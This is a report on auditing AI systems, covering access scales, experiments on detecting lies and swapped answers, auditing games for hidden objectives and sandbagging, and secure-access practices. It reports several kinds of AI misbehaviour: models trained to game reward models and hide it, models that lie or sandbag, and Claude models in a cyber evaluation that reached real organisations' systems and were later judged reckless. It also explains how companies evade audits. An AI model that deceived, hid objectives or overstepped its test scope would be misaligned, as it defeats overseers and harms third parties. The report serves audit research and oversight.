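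Casper and colleagues add a reason for resisting deeper access that companies are less likely to give themselves. Such access could expose weak performance or careless risk management, and lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. They also cite Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input and output testing. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

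Companies' fear of leaks is legitimate, but it is more a reason to control how auditors see sensitive material than to withhold it. Casper and colleagues point out that companies already trust employees with the same secrets, even though competitors regularly try to hire them. Fear of embarrassment deserves less sympathy, because an audit is meant to find the faults that would embarrass the company. Outsiders, though, cannot easily tell which fear is behind a refusal to give access.

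### What accountants do when access falls short

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 210* (2026), the Irish edition of an international standard, requires managers to accept three duties before a financial audit starts. They must give the auditor all the relevant information they know of, anything further the auditor asks for, and unrestricted access to the people the auditor needs to question. If they will not agree, the auditor must turn the work down unless the law requires it. The auditor must also refuse if managers propose limits so severe that no opinion would be possible. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 210* (2009) already contained the same requirements.

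A companion standard covers limits that appear after the work has begun. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) tells the auditor to ask managers to lift the restriction, then to raise it with the people who oversee them, and to look for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails, the next step depends on how much the missing evidence could matter:

- If the possible errors are material (serious enough to matter to readers) but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the gap.
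- If they could also be pervasive, the auditor withdraws. Where withdrawal is not practicable or lawful, the auditor disclaims an opinion, which means stating that there was not enough evidence to form one.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts cannot approve one section of them in the same report. The report must say that the auditor "was engaged to audit" the accounts, not that the auditor audited them.

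AI auditing has no equivalent. If it had, the pymetrics audit might have called for a qualified opinion, or something stronger, because the bias group went unaudited and a flaw in it could have had pervasive effects. If ORCAA saw only documentation at HireVue, as Brookings reported, an accountant in its place could hardly have given an opinion on whether the assessments were fair.

The rule would be harder to enforce in AI. An accountant is in a position to refuse a client because the law requires many companies to produce audited accounts, and a disclaimed opinion alarms banks and shareholders. An AI developer whose auditor withdraws can often release its product anyway. But AI auditors could adopt the reporting part of the rule now, by stating each restriction next to the conclusion it weakens.

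### Two scales for describing access

In January 2026, two groups proposed scales that would make such restrictions easier to state. Charnock and colleagues grade the access an evaluator gets when testing a model for dangerous abilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only version; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tools; the company's assertions about its own tests; safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 working days |
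| AL2 | Fine-tuning; choice of sampling method; output probabilities; responses of the filters | Settings of the product and its connections to tools and data; detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets; direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of datasets; design of the software that runs the model as an agent; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 working days |

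They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the results. In their view, AL2 was already "clearly within reach" for frontier AI companies, but no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. The paper describes AL1 as giving evaluators minimal time, but it sets the same 20-day minimum for AL1 and AL2. No level includes interviews or decision logs, because the scale is for evaluating models, not auditing companies.

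Brundage and colleagues use AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditors receive | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with written reasoning and logits; filters on or off; organisation chart; signed statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
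| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; some training data; decision and incident records; interviews across several departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; safety-related internal messages; authority to examine anything and interview all relevant staff | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
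| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; several independently chosen audit teams; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit by the standards of some other industries. When they wrote, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 with some investment, and the two highest levels perhaps in 2027. They call the cost figures loose estimates.

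Both scales are based on earlier literature and expert judgement, not on counts of the faults auditors catch at each level. They are most useful as a shared vocabulary. For example, a reader told that an audit reached AAL-1 knows that the auditors largely relied on the company's statements about what they did not test.

### Checking one claim

Suppose a company released a model on 1 June and says, "This model was tested for biological risk before release." In July it invites auditors to check that claim.

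The claim is about the company's conduct, so the auditors should first ask for the test report, the raw logs behind it and the record of the decision to release. They can learn from these what questions the testers asked, on which dates, and whether the people who approved the release had seen the results. Asking the model about pathogens would show what it can do in July, but not what the company did in May. White-box access would not settle the matter either, because a model's weights hold no record of who tested it.

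Next, the auditors need to know whether the company tested "this model". Suppose the logs show that testing ended on 12 May, but the training records show that training continued until 25 May. The company then tested an earlier version. To find out whether the difference matters, the auditors could rerun a sample of the tests on both versions, for which they would need the saved checkpoint of the earlier one. They should also confirm that the version they received is the one customers use.

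A model could be described as "tested for biological risk" even if it was only given fifty multiple-choice questions and refused to answer them. To judge whether the testing was adequate, auditors need a standard to measure it against, the test questions, and a helpful-only version of the model to show what the refusals may have hidden. They would also want to interview the biologists who designed the tests. The biologists might say, for example, that they had no time to test whether the model could help a novice fix a failed experiment, and the report might not mention that omission.

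On Charnock and colleagues' scale, an evaluator at AL1 would receive the company's assertion that it had done the tests, and one at AL2 would receive a description of the methods. Only an evaluator at AL3 would receive the full reports and transcripts, along with white-box access, which this claim does not require. Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels, so a company could reasonably share its files here without giving access to its weights. Brundage and colleagues' AAL-2 fits the claim better because it includes testing logs, decision records and interviews. They give a very similar finding as their example of what an AAL-2 audit could conclude, in which the auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure.

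The auditors would still have to consider whether the logs were genuine. Running a large set of tests uses computing power, so they could compare the dates in the logs with the company's records of computing use. This could expose a forger who altered only the logs, but not one who also altered the computing records. Brundage and colleagues do not expect an audit below AAL-3 to catch sophisticated fraud.

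## How much does more access improve an audit?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an audit improves from one access level to the next, which the two access scales do not show. They tested three audit tasks and also varied the number of queries and the computing power, to see whether a company that refuses deeper access could offer more of those instead.

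### How the experiments worked

Goyal and colleagues simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do a single audit task. The probe takes in whatever an auditor could get from the audited model, such as a batch of queries with the model's answers, and returns an estimate or a verdict. They trained each probe on examples for which they knew the right answer, then tested it on new ones.

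They varied three resources:

- Access began with the model's answer alone, then added the scores or probabilities behind the answer, then the hidden layers. A neural network turns an input into an output in steps, and each hidden layer holds the numbers it computes at one step. The probe got the layer nearest the output first.
- Data meant the number of queries, or in the third task the number of transcripts.
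- Compute meant the size of the probe, counted in parameters (the numbers it adjusts during training).

Goyal and colleagues trained probes at every combination of these, 64 times each, and drew the results as level curves, which join combinations that give equally good audits. If 1,000 queries without hidden layers and 100 queries with one layer lie on the same curve, an auditor could accept either. If no number of queries without the layer reaches the curve, the company can't make up for withholding the layer by allowing more queries.

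They measured the quality of estimates by the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the truth. If a probe is wrong by 0.05 on one model and 0.07 on another, its mean absolute error is 0.06. For yes-or-no verdicts, they used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

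The scores are a lower bound, because a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. A probe also can't ask a follow-up question about a strange answer, as a human auditor would.

### Estimating a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. If a model approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, adjusting the training to give some large gaps and others small ones. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries to each model.

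More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was fairly large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries.

This is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without special access. The difficulty is sampling error. Suppose an auditor has no probe, sends 50 queries for each group, and subtracts one approval rate from the other. If the model approves about half of each group, the standard error is about 0.10, so when the measured gap is 0.15, the true gap might be 0.05 or 0.25. With 5,000 queries for each group, the standard error falls to 0.01.

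Auditors can also get more data by sharing it. In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues studied auditors who each test the same model for a different kind of bias, such as gender or race. Pooling their queries and answers generally made all their estimates more accurate, but planning the queries together in advance sometimes made the estimates worse as the number of auditors grew.

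The result supports Cen and Alur's view that auditors often do not need to see inside a system, at least for a narrow question about outputs (Cen co-wrote both papers). But the classifiers had only five inputs and three small hidden layers, so a real hiring or lending model may behave differently. The experiment also assumed that the company answers the queries honestly.

### Passing a test by answering selectively

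A company that knows which queries come from the auditor can treat them differently, so that its model appears fair only during the audit. Researchers call this fairwashing, a concept that *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) credits to Aïvodji and colleagues.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case outside the laboratory, from a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Japanese regulators were searching the library for scams, and Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names they used. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators and spared Meta the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

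Godinot and colleagues worked out how little a company needs to change to pass a fairness test. The minimum number of false answers is:

(true gap − permitted gap) × number of queries about the smaller group, rounded up

Suppose an auditor sends 400 queries, 200 for each group, and the gap between the groups' rates exceeds the limit by 0.01. Each false answer changes one group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two false answers can hide the excess. Hiding an excess of 0.10 would take 20. If the smaller group made up only 40 of the 400 queries, four false answers in that group could hide the same 0.10 excess.

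An auditor who sees only the answers can set traps by including some queries whose true answers they already know, perhaps from the public version of the service. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the company falsifies the answer to a canary, the auditor catches it. The chance of this depends on the share of answers the company changes:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here m is the number of false answers, n the number of queries, k the number of canaries, and q the chance that the company fails to recognise a canary. Suppose an audit uses 400 queries with 50 canaries, and the company recognises one canary in five, so q is 0.8. The auditor would catch the company about 87 per cent of the time if it falsified 20 answers, but only about 18 per cent of the time if it falsified two. Black-box audits are therefore weakest against a company that is only slightly over the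 limit.

Godinot and colleagues propose making cheating harder by hiding the real test inside a larger one. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of possible queries, and the company answers all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves a sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning which answers the auditor read. This requires the company's cooperation because it must answer the whole list.

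They calculated the effect for models trained on several datasets, including the COMPAS records of American defendants. To hide half of the model's racial gap in an ordinary audit, a company would have to falsify 39 of 1,389 answers, and an auditor with 50 canaries would catch it 68 per cent of the time. With the hidden sample, the company would have to falsify 156 of 2,778 answers, and the auditor would catch it 90 per cent of the time. On a dataset of social media posts in which the smaller group made up 8 per cent, detection rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

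The improvement also depends on how much risk the company will take. Godinot and colleagues assumed that it wants at least an 80 per cent chance of passing. Since it does not know which answers the auditor will read, it has to remove more of the gap than the limit requires, and the extra changes make it easier to catch. A company that accepts an even chance of passing could falsify about 78 of the 2,778 answers. This is the same share as in the ordinary audit, so the auditor would catch it no more often. But the company would still fail the audit about half the time, which may be enough to deter it.

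The hidden sample cannot help if the company corrects its answers across the entire list but still treats its customers as before. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* proposes checking the audit answers against a second data source that the auditor trusts, even if the two sources do not match perfectly.

### Detecting swapped answers from inside the model

Goyal and colleagues' second task tested whether deeper access could expose the cheating directly. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, again on invented data, and simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, if an auditor submits a loan application that the model would reject, the developer finds a very similar application that the model approves with about the same confidence and reports that result instead.

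When the probe received only the yes-or-no answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. An approval looks the same whichever application produced it, so the probe would have to be able to predict the model's answers to detect the swap.

Access helped more than any other factor tested. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of it that later layers lose. These gains bring the average AUROC to only about 0.69, but that average includes probes that had a single query per model and did little better than chance. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

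The probe's performance also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a side experiment, the simulated developer substituted the nearest input with the opposite outcome. The model gives such borderline inputs scores close to zero, so the swaps could be detected almost perfectly from the raw score alone. A more determined developer might invent the hidden layers too. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test it, because the simulated developer always handed over genuine layers from the substitute input.

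Auditors who run the model themselves have less need for such detection. The Northeastern team could train pymetrics' models on data they chose, so nobody at the company handled the queries or the answers. Such an auditor still needs proof that the model is the one customers use.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the model answers under an instruction, hidden from the user, to be truthful or to deceive. In one, Llama denied that Bishkek was a city and called it "a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine". A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model reliably got the statement right under neutral conditions. The probe received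 the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

Access again mattered most, but access to one hidden layer was nearly as useful as access to several. The layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The best audits reached an AUROC of 0.98 or more, where 1 is perfect. A detector of about that quality might catch 90 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, 100,000 replies contain 100 lies. The detector would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag nearly 5,000 honest replies, so an auditor could use it to choose which replies to read, but not as grounds for accusing a company.

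### What a company could offer instead of access

A company might refuse access to the model's hidden layers but give the auditor as many transcripts as they want. The table shows the average AUROC for the largest probes. In every column, the probe also had the reply's text and a summary of the probabilities the model assigned to the words in that reply.

| Model | 100 transcripts, no hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
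|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.727 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

On average, the company's offer of thirty times as many transcripts helps the auditor slightly less than access to a single hidden layer would. The extra transcripts raise the auditor's score from 0.73 to 0.90, while the hidden layer alone raises it to 0.92. An auditor who gets both reaches 0.98, so the two are only partly substitutes. If the company also withheld the word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts would give only 0.86.

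The benefit of access to a hidden layer varied widely between models. On Mistral, 1,000 transcripts without a hidden layer scored 0.856, slightly more than 100 transcripts with one, so the layer was worth about ten times the data. On Gemma it was worth about thirty times the data. On Qwen, no amount of data that Goyal and colleagues tried came close to making up for the lack of a hidden layer.

An auditor would have trouble knowing the exchange rate for a particular model in advance, because measuring it requires all the access in dispute, as well as the right answers. Goyal and colleagues say their method is for researchers in controlled settings, and they warn that an access requirement based on one model may not suit another. At best, an auditor could negotiate from results on similar models.

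Unlimited queries are also worth less than the table suggests, because the transcripts behind it were already labeled. Liars' Bench had established what the model would say about each statement under neutral conditions, and an auditor would have to do that work before training a detector. On the other hand, the 3,000 transcripts covered only about 300 different statements, so a more varied set might have helped more.

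### Unfamiliar lies

After testing the probes on the kind of lie they were trained on, Goyal and colleagues tried them on three other kinds. In the first, the model denies knowing the answer to a question when the user states a harmful purpose. In the second, it gives such a user a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, it describes its own character as the opposite of what it usually claims.

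With all the data and access available, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Results ranged from 0.87 for Qwen's denials of knowledge to 0.47 for Mistral's changed answers, which is slightly worse than guessing.

More access or data sometimes lowered scores. On the changed answers, Llama's score was 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49 with every hidden layer. When the probe could use hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028. The probe probably learned the features of one kind of lying, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie, and learned them more thoroughly with more data and access. Larger probes raised the score, but by only 0.03 on average.

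An auditor does not know beforehand what kind of lie a model might tell, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to a real audit than 0.99. The same doubt applies to the exchange rates in the table, since they are for a kind of lie the auditor has already seen labelled examples of.

### When the auditor does not know what to look for

The probes were built to answer a known question. In an auditing game, by contrast, one team plants a fault in a model and other teams try to find out what it is. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known game.

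Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the set-up. The first team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, by doing whatever those programs overrate. The team also trained it not to reveal this objective. The auditing teams, who did not know the objective, could use behavioural tests, tools for reading the model's internal workings, and analysis of its training data.

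*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

The game does not prove that auditors need white-box access, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The Google DeepMind paper says that success "relied heavily" on samples of that data, and the game cannot show what the losing team would have found with the data alone. Four teams and one planted objective are also too few to estimate the size of the advantage.

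Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had at most one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

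With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI model to write a variety of opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with them.

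The agent often had the evidence and failed to use it. One model habitually cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A white-box tool pointed to features connected with competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool altered models' activations to push them towards honesty. These models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued the false leads. Its success rate with that tool fell to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use such tools better.

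AuditBench and the 2025 game conflict less than they appear to. AuditBench's tools did not give the agent the model's training data, which seems to have helped the human teams in the game most. The best black-box tools still required some cooperation from the company, because many chat services do not let customers have the model continue raw text. A company that offers only its public chat window therefore gives auditors less access than AuditBench's "black-box" tools require.

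Even generous access may not be enough when a model hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports on a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran, in which auditors correctly classified only one of five models before they could train the models, and two of five afterwards.

### What documents and interviews add

The 2025 game suggests that a company's records, which include its training data, can matter at least as much as a model's internals. None of these experiments measured what an auditor gains from internal documents or staff interviews. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) comes closest, because it varied how much the auditors knew beforehand. Its static black-box tests detected none of the planted loyalties at the three lowest levels of briefing, even when the auditors knew what activated the loyalty.

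Goyal and colleagues say that researchers could extend their method to documents and logs. That would be difficult, because the method needs many examples with known answers. A probe can train on 1,155 invented classifiers, but it isn't feasible to invent that many companies, each with its own files, staff and concealed mistakes. A more practical test might resemble the auditing game. Researchers could plant a fault, such as a safety test that staff skipped before a release, in a realistic set of company records, then give some audit teams only the records and others both the records and interviews.

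Brundage and colleagues put source code, logs and organisational records in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, and report that outsiders' access to source code, training data and internal test results is still highly limited. Until someone measures how much outside-the-box access improves an audit, auditors have to justify requests for it by the kind of claim they are checking. A company that wants to refuse can fairly point out that the experiments so far don't measure the benefit, but this is partly because researchers have had so few chances to do so.

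## How can a company give access without exposing secrets or creating new risks?

Even a company that wants a thorough audit has reasons to worry about letting outsiders in. Someone could steal the model's weights or take trade secrets to a rival. Users' personal data could leak, and a written finding could end up in a lawsuit. A test could also go wrong and harm people uninvolved in the audit, as happened several times in 2026. The public evidence for the other risks comes mostly from cases that involved no auditor.

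The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published a framework for managing these dangers in May 2026. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and the advice of 39 experts, including people from frontier AI companies. Google supported the project. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their real-world examples do not necessarily involve evaluators.

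### Which fears have evidence behind them

The closest thing to a theft of weights through outside access involved Meta's LLaMA language model. In February 2023, Meta sent the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta could not take back the copies it had given the researchers. An auditor who uses the weights only on the company's own machines does not hold a copy that could leak.

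A thief can also imitate a model by distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models by misusing a service open to paying customers. An auditor's few thousand queries would add little to that risk.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are short. Weights may fill terabytes, but an auditor can memorize a training trick. Hurel and colleagues give the example of an insider, a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing information about the company's AI computing systems. Companies still take the risk from auditors seriously. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators see confidential evidence but redacted most of what they had found most informative,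 to avoid helping other developers.

The closest example involving personal data is from 2025, when thieves stole the access tokens of a chatbot from Salesloft, a supplier whose clients had connected the chatbot to their customer records. The thieves used the tokens to take large volumes of data. Salesloft was not an auditor, but a thief could use an auditor's stolen account in much the same way.

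The framework's risk categories do not include legal exposure. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA has said that she lost work because of lawyers' fears, so the worry does stop some audits, but her account does not show how often audits lead to court cases.

### How the RUSI framework rates access

Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access would help someone cause each kind of harm. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps noticeably, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. The table gives some of their ratings, with a dash where they thought the risk did not apply.

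| What the evaluator can do or see | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Read weights and activations | High | Medium | – | High |
| Change weights | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| See test results | – | Medium | Low | High |

They consider the power to change weights the most dangerous overall, because someone could remove safeguards or add hidden behaviour. This probably overstates the danger for most audits. If the auditor fine-tunes a separate copy that is never used in the live service, customers are unaffected. The remaining danger is that someone steals a copy without safeguards.

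Test results have a high rating even though an evaluator who has only the results cannot access the model. The rating is high because a record of what a model can be tricked into doing would be useful to criminals, and auditors often keep such records on their own computers, where the company's security cannot protect them.

All the ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They want evaluators and companies to collect data on real incidents and use it to correct the ratings.

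### Letting auditors look without taking anything away

The simplest protection is to have auditors work on the company's premises, where they can read documents and question staff, then leave with only the notes they agreed to take. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and using AI to summarise anything too sensitive to share directly. Such a summary could leave out damaging information, so someone the auditor trusts should compare a sample of summaries with the originals.

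Anthropic has adopted the on-site approach. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplied. A company laptop can block uploads and memory sticks, and record every file the user opens. That record would help to trace a leak, but the company could also use it to see what the auditors suspect. The Northeastern team auditing pymetrics had tried to hide its suspicions from the company. An audit agreement could let a separate security team hold the records and open them only after a suspected leak.

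Each auditor should also have a personal account that opens only the systems the audit requires, needs a physical security key to log in, and has an expiry date. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry because a forgotten account can stay open for months after the audit. They also warn that stolen credentials make every other kind of access more dangerous.

With remote execution, the auditor never handles the material at all. Suppose an auditor wants to test whether a model's hidden layers reveal when it is lying:

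1. The company describes the format of its data and supplies a dummy file.
2. The auditor writes the test and tries it on the dummy file or on a model with public weights.
3. The company checks that the code does what the auditor says and does not copy anything it shouldn't.
4. The code runs on the company's machines with the real model.
5. A reviewer reads the output and sends the auditor the approved part, perhaps a single score.

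Limiting how much data the auditor can receive protects weights very well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At one megabyte a day, smuggling out the weights would take more than 5,000 years. The limit doesn't protect a short secret, such as the list of sources behind a training set, so a person still has to read what the auditor receives.

This protection requires the auditor to trust the company more, because the company sees the test beforehand and could run it on a different model. The auditor can include a few cases with known answers, as Godinot and colleagues proposed for queries, but these reveal only some kinds of cheating. Remote execution is also slow, because an auditor who notices something odd has to write new code and wait for approval.

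A secure enclave deals with part of the trust problem. It is an isolated part of a processor that keeps data encrypted while working on it, so that even the machine's owner cannot easily read it. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program it loaded. In principle, this lets the company hide its weights from the auditor and the auditor hide the test questions from the company. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves for access to weights, together with environments that block exports. But an enclave does not show whether the company loaded the right model.

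### Fingerprints of the audited model

An auditor can check which model the company loaded by using a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters. If a single number in the weights changes, the fingerprint comes out completely different, and the function is designed so that nobody can feasibly make a second file that matches. The company can publish the fingerprint because it does not reveal the weights. The check has three steps:

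1. Before the audit, the company publishes the fingerprint of the weights it intends to release.
2. The auditors calculate the fingerprint of the copy they are testing and compare the two.
3. After release, someone independent calculates the fingerprint of the weights on the live servers, and repeats this from time to time.

If all three match, the auditors tested the same weights those servers hold. Without the third step, they know only that they tested the file the company named in advance.

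Even three matches do not prove that customers' questions reach those servers. The company might load the audited weights on the machines it shows the inspector and send most customers to a cheaper model. The fingerprint also does not cover the filters, standing instructions or connected tools, which can all change what a customer experiences, and it does not show whether the model is safe.

A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint completely but may barely affect the model's answers. The auditors should then ask for an explanation and rerun some tests on the rounded version.

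A newer technique links the fingerprint to individual answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. It uses a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that can show a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers involved. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving a response takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as normal.

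That is far too expensive to do for every answer, but auditors could use it for spot checks. Proving one response in 1,000 would add 7 to 9.5 per cent to the computing bill. If a company secretly used another model for 1 per cent of its answers, an auditor who demanded proofs for 300 random answers would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one the company could not prove. This works only if the company must record its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will choose.

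### How an evaluator keeps secrets

Protecting a company's secrets also depends on how auditors handle what they learn. Under confidentiality rules published in February, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to accessible only to a small group. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can use it or see its answers. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made it. Staff can reach most systems only from approved devices. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year, and outside experts advise it on an ongoing basis.

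Many of the rules are about slips in conversation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They learn not to put sensitive names in calendar entries, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and not to bet on prediction markets about topics they may have inside knowledge of. They also learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to something. If an employee denied having three companies' new models, a listener might guess that METR had a fourth company's model. METR logs and reviews slips and near-misses.

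The rules also restrict what staff may say about AI companies. An employee may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. But outside official communications, employees should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, because these could reveal confidential results. The restriction is sensible, but it limits what the people who know most about unreleased models can say informally, so the public depends more on their official reports.

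### Security failures at METR

METR had two security incidents soon afterwards, despite good rules. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March someone had stolen a key to publicly available models from a server that a researcher had set up outside METR's infrastructure. The thief used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of computing and because the developer had provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill. METR's practice of separating sensitive work limited the damage, because the researcher had no access to confidential models.

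The separation worked less well in May, when METR had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished test results. The database should have covered only non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive material. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. At about the same time, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models were probing METR's public systems, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or reached any confidential data.

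METR has since hired a head of security, moved its public services away from its internal systems, and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. This account of the incident is METR's own, and METR made minor wording changes after showing the text to several AI companies, but it worked with outside security consultants on the investigation. The May incident is good evidence for the RUSI framework's high rating for accidental exposure of test results.

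### Accidents during outside testing

More serious accidents harmed organisations that had no part in the tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into practice computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, had left the connection open. Three models got into the real systems of three organisations, and in the worst case reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

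Anthropic found these incidents in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and checks by either could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

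In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in an environment built by the same partner. The company's own search in July had missed it, but the company found it while collecting transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The models' behavior contributed to the events, as did the open connection. Anthropic first described the events as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but later concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model will stop on its own when it strays outside the test.

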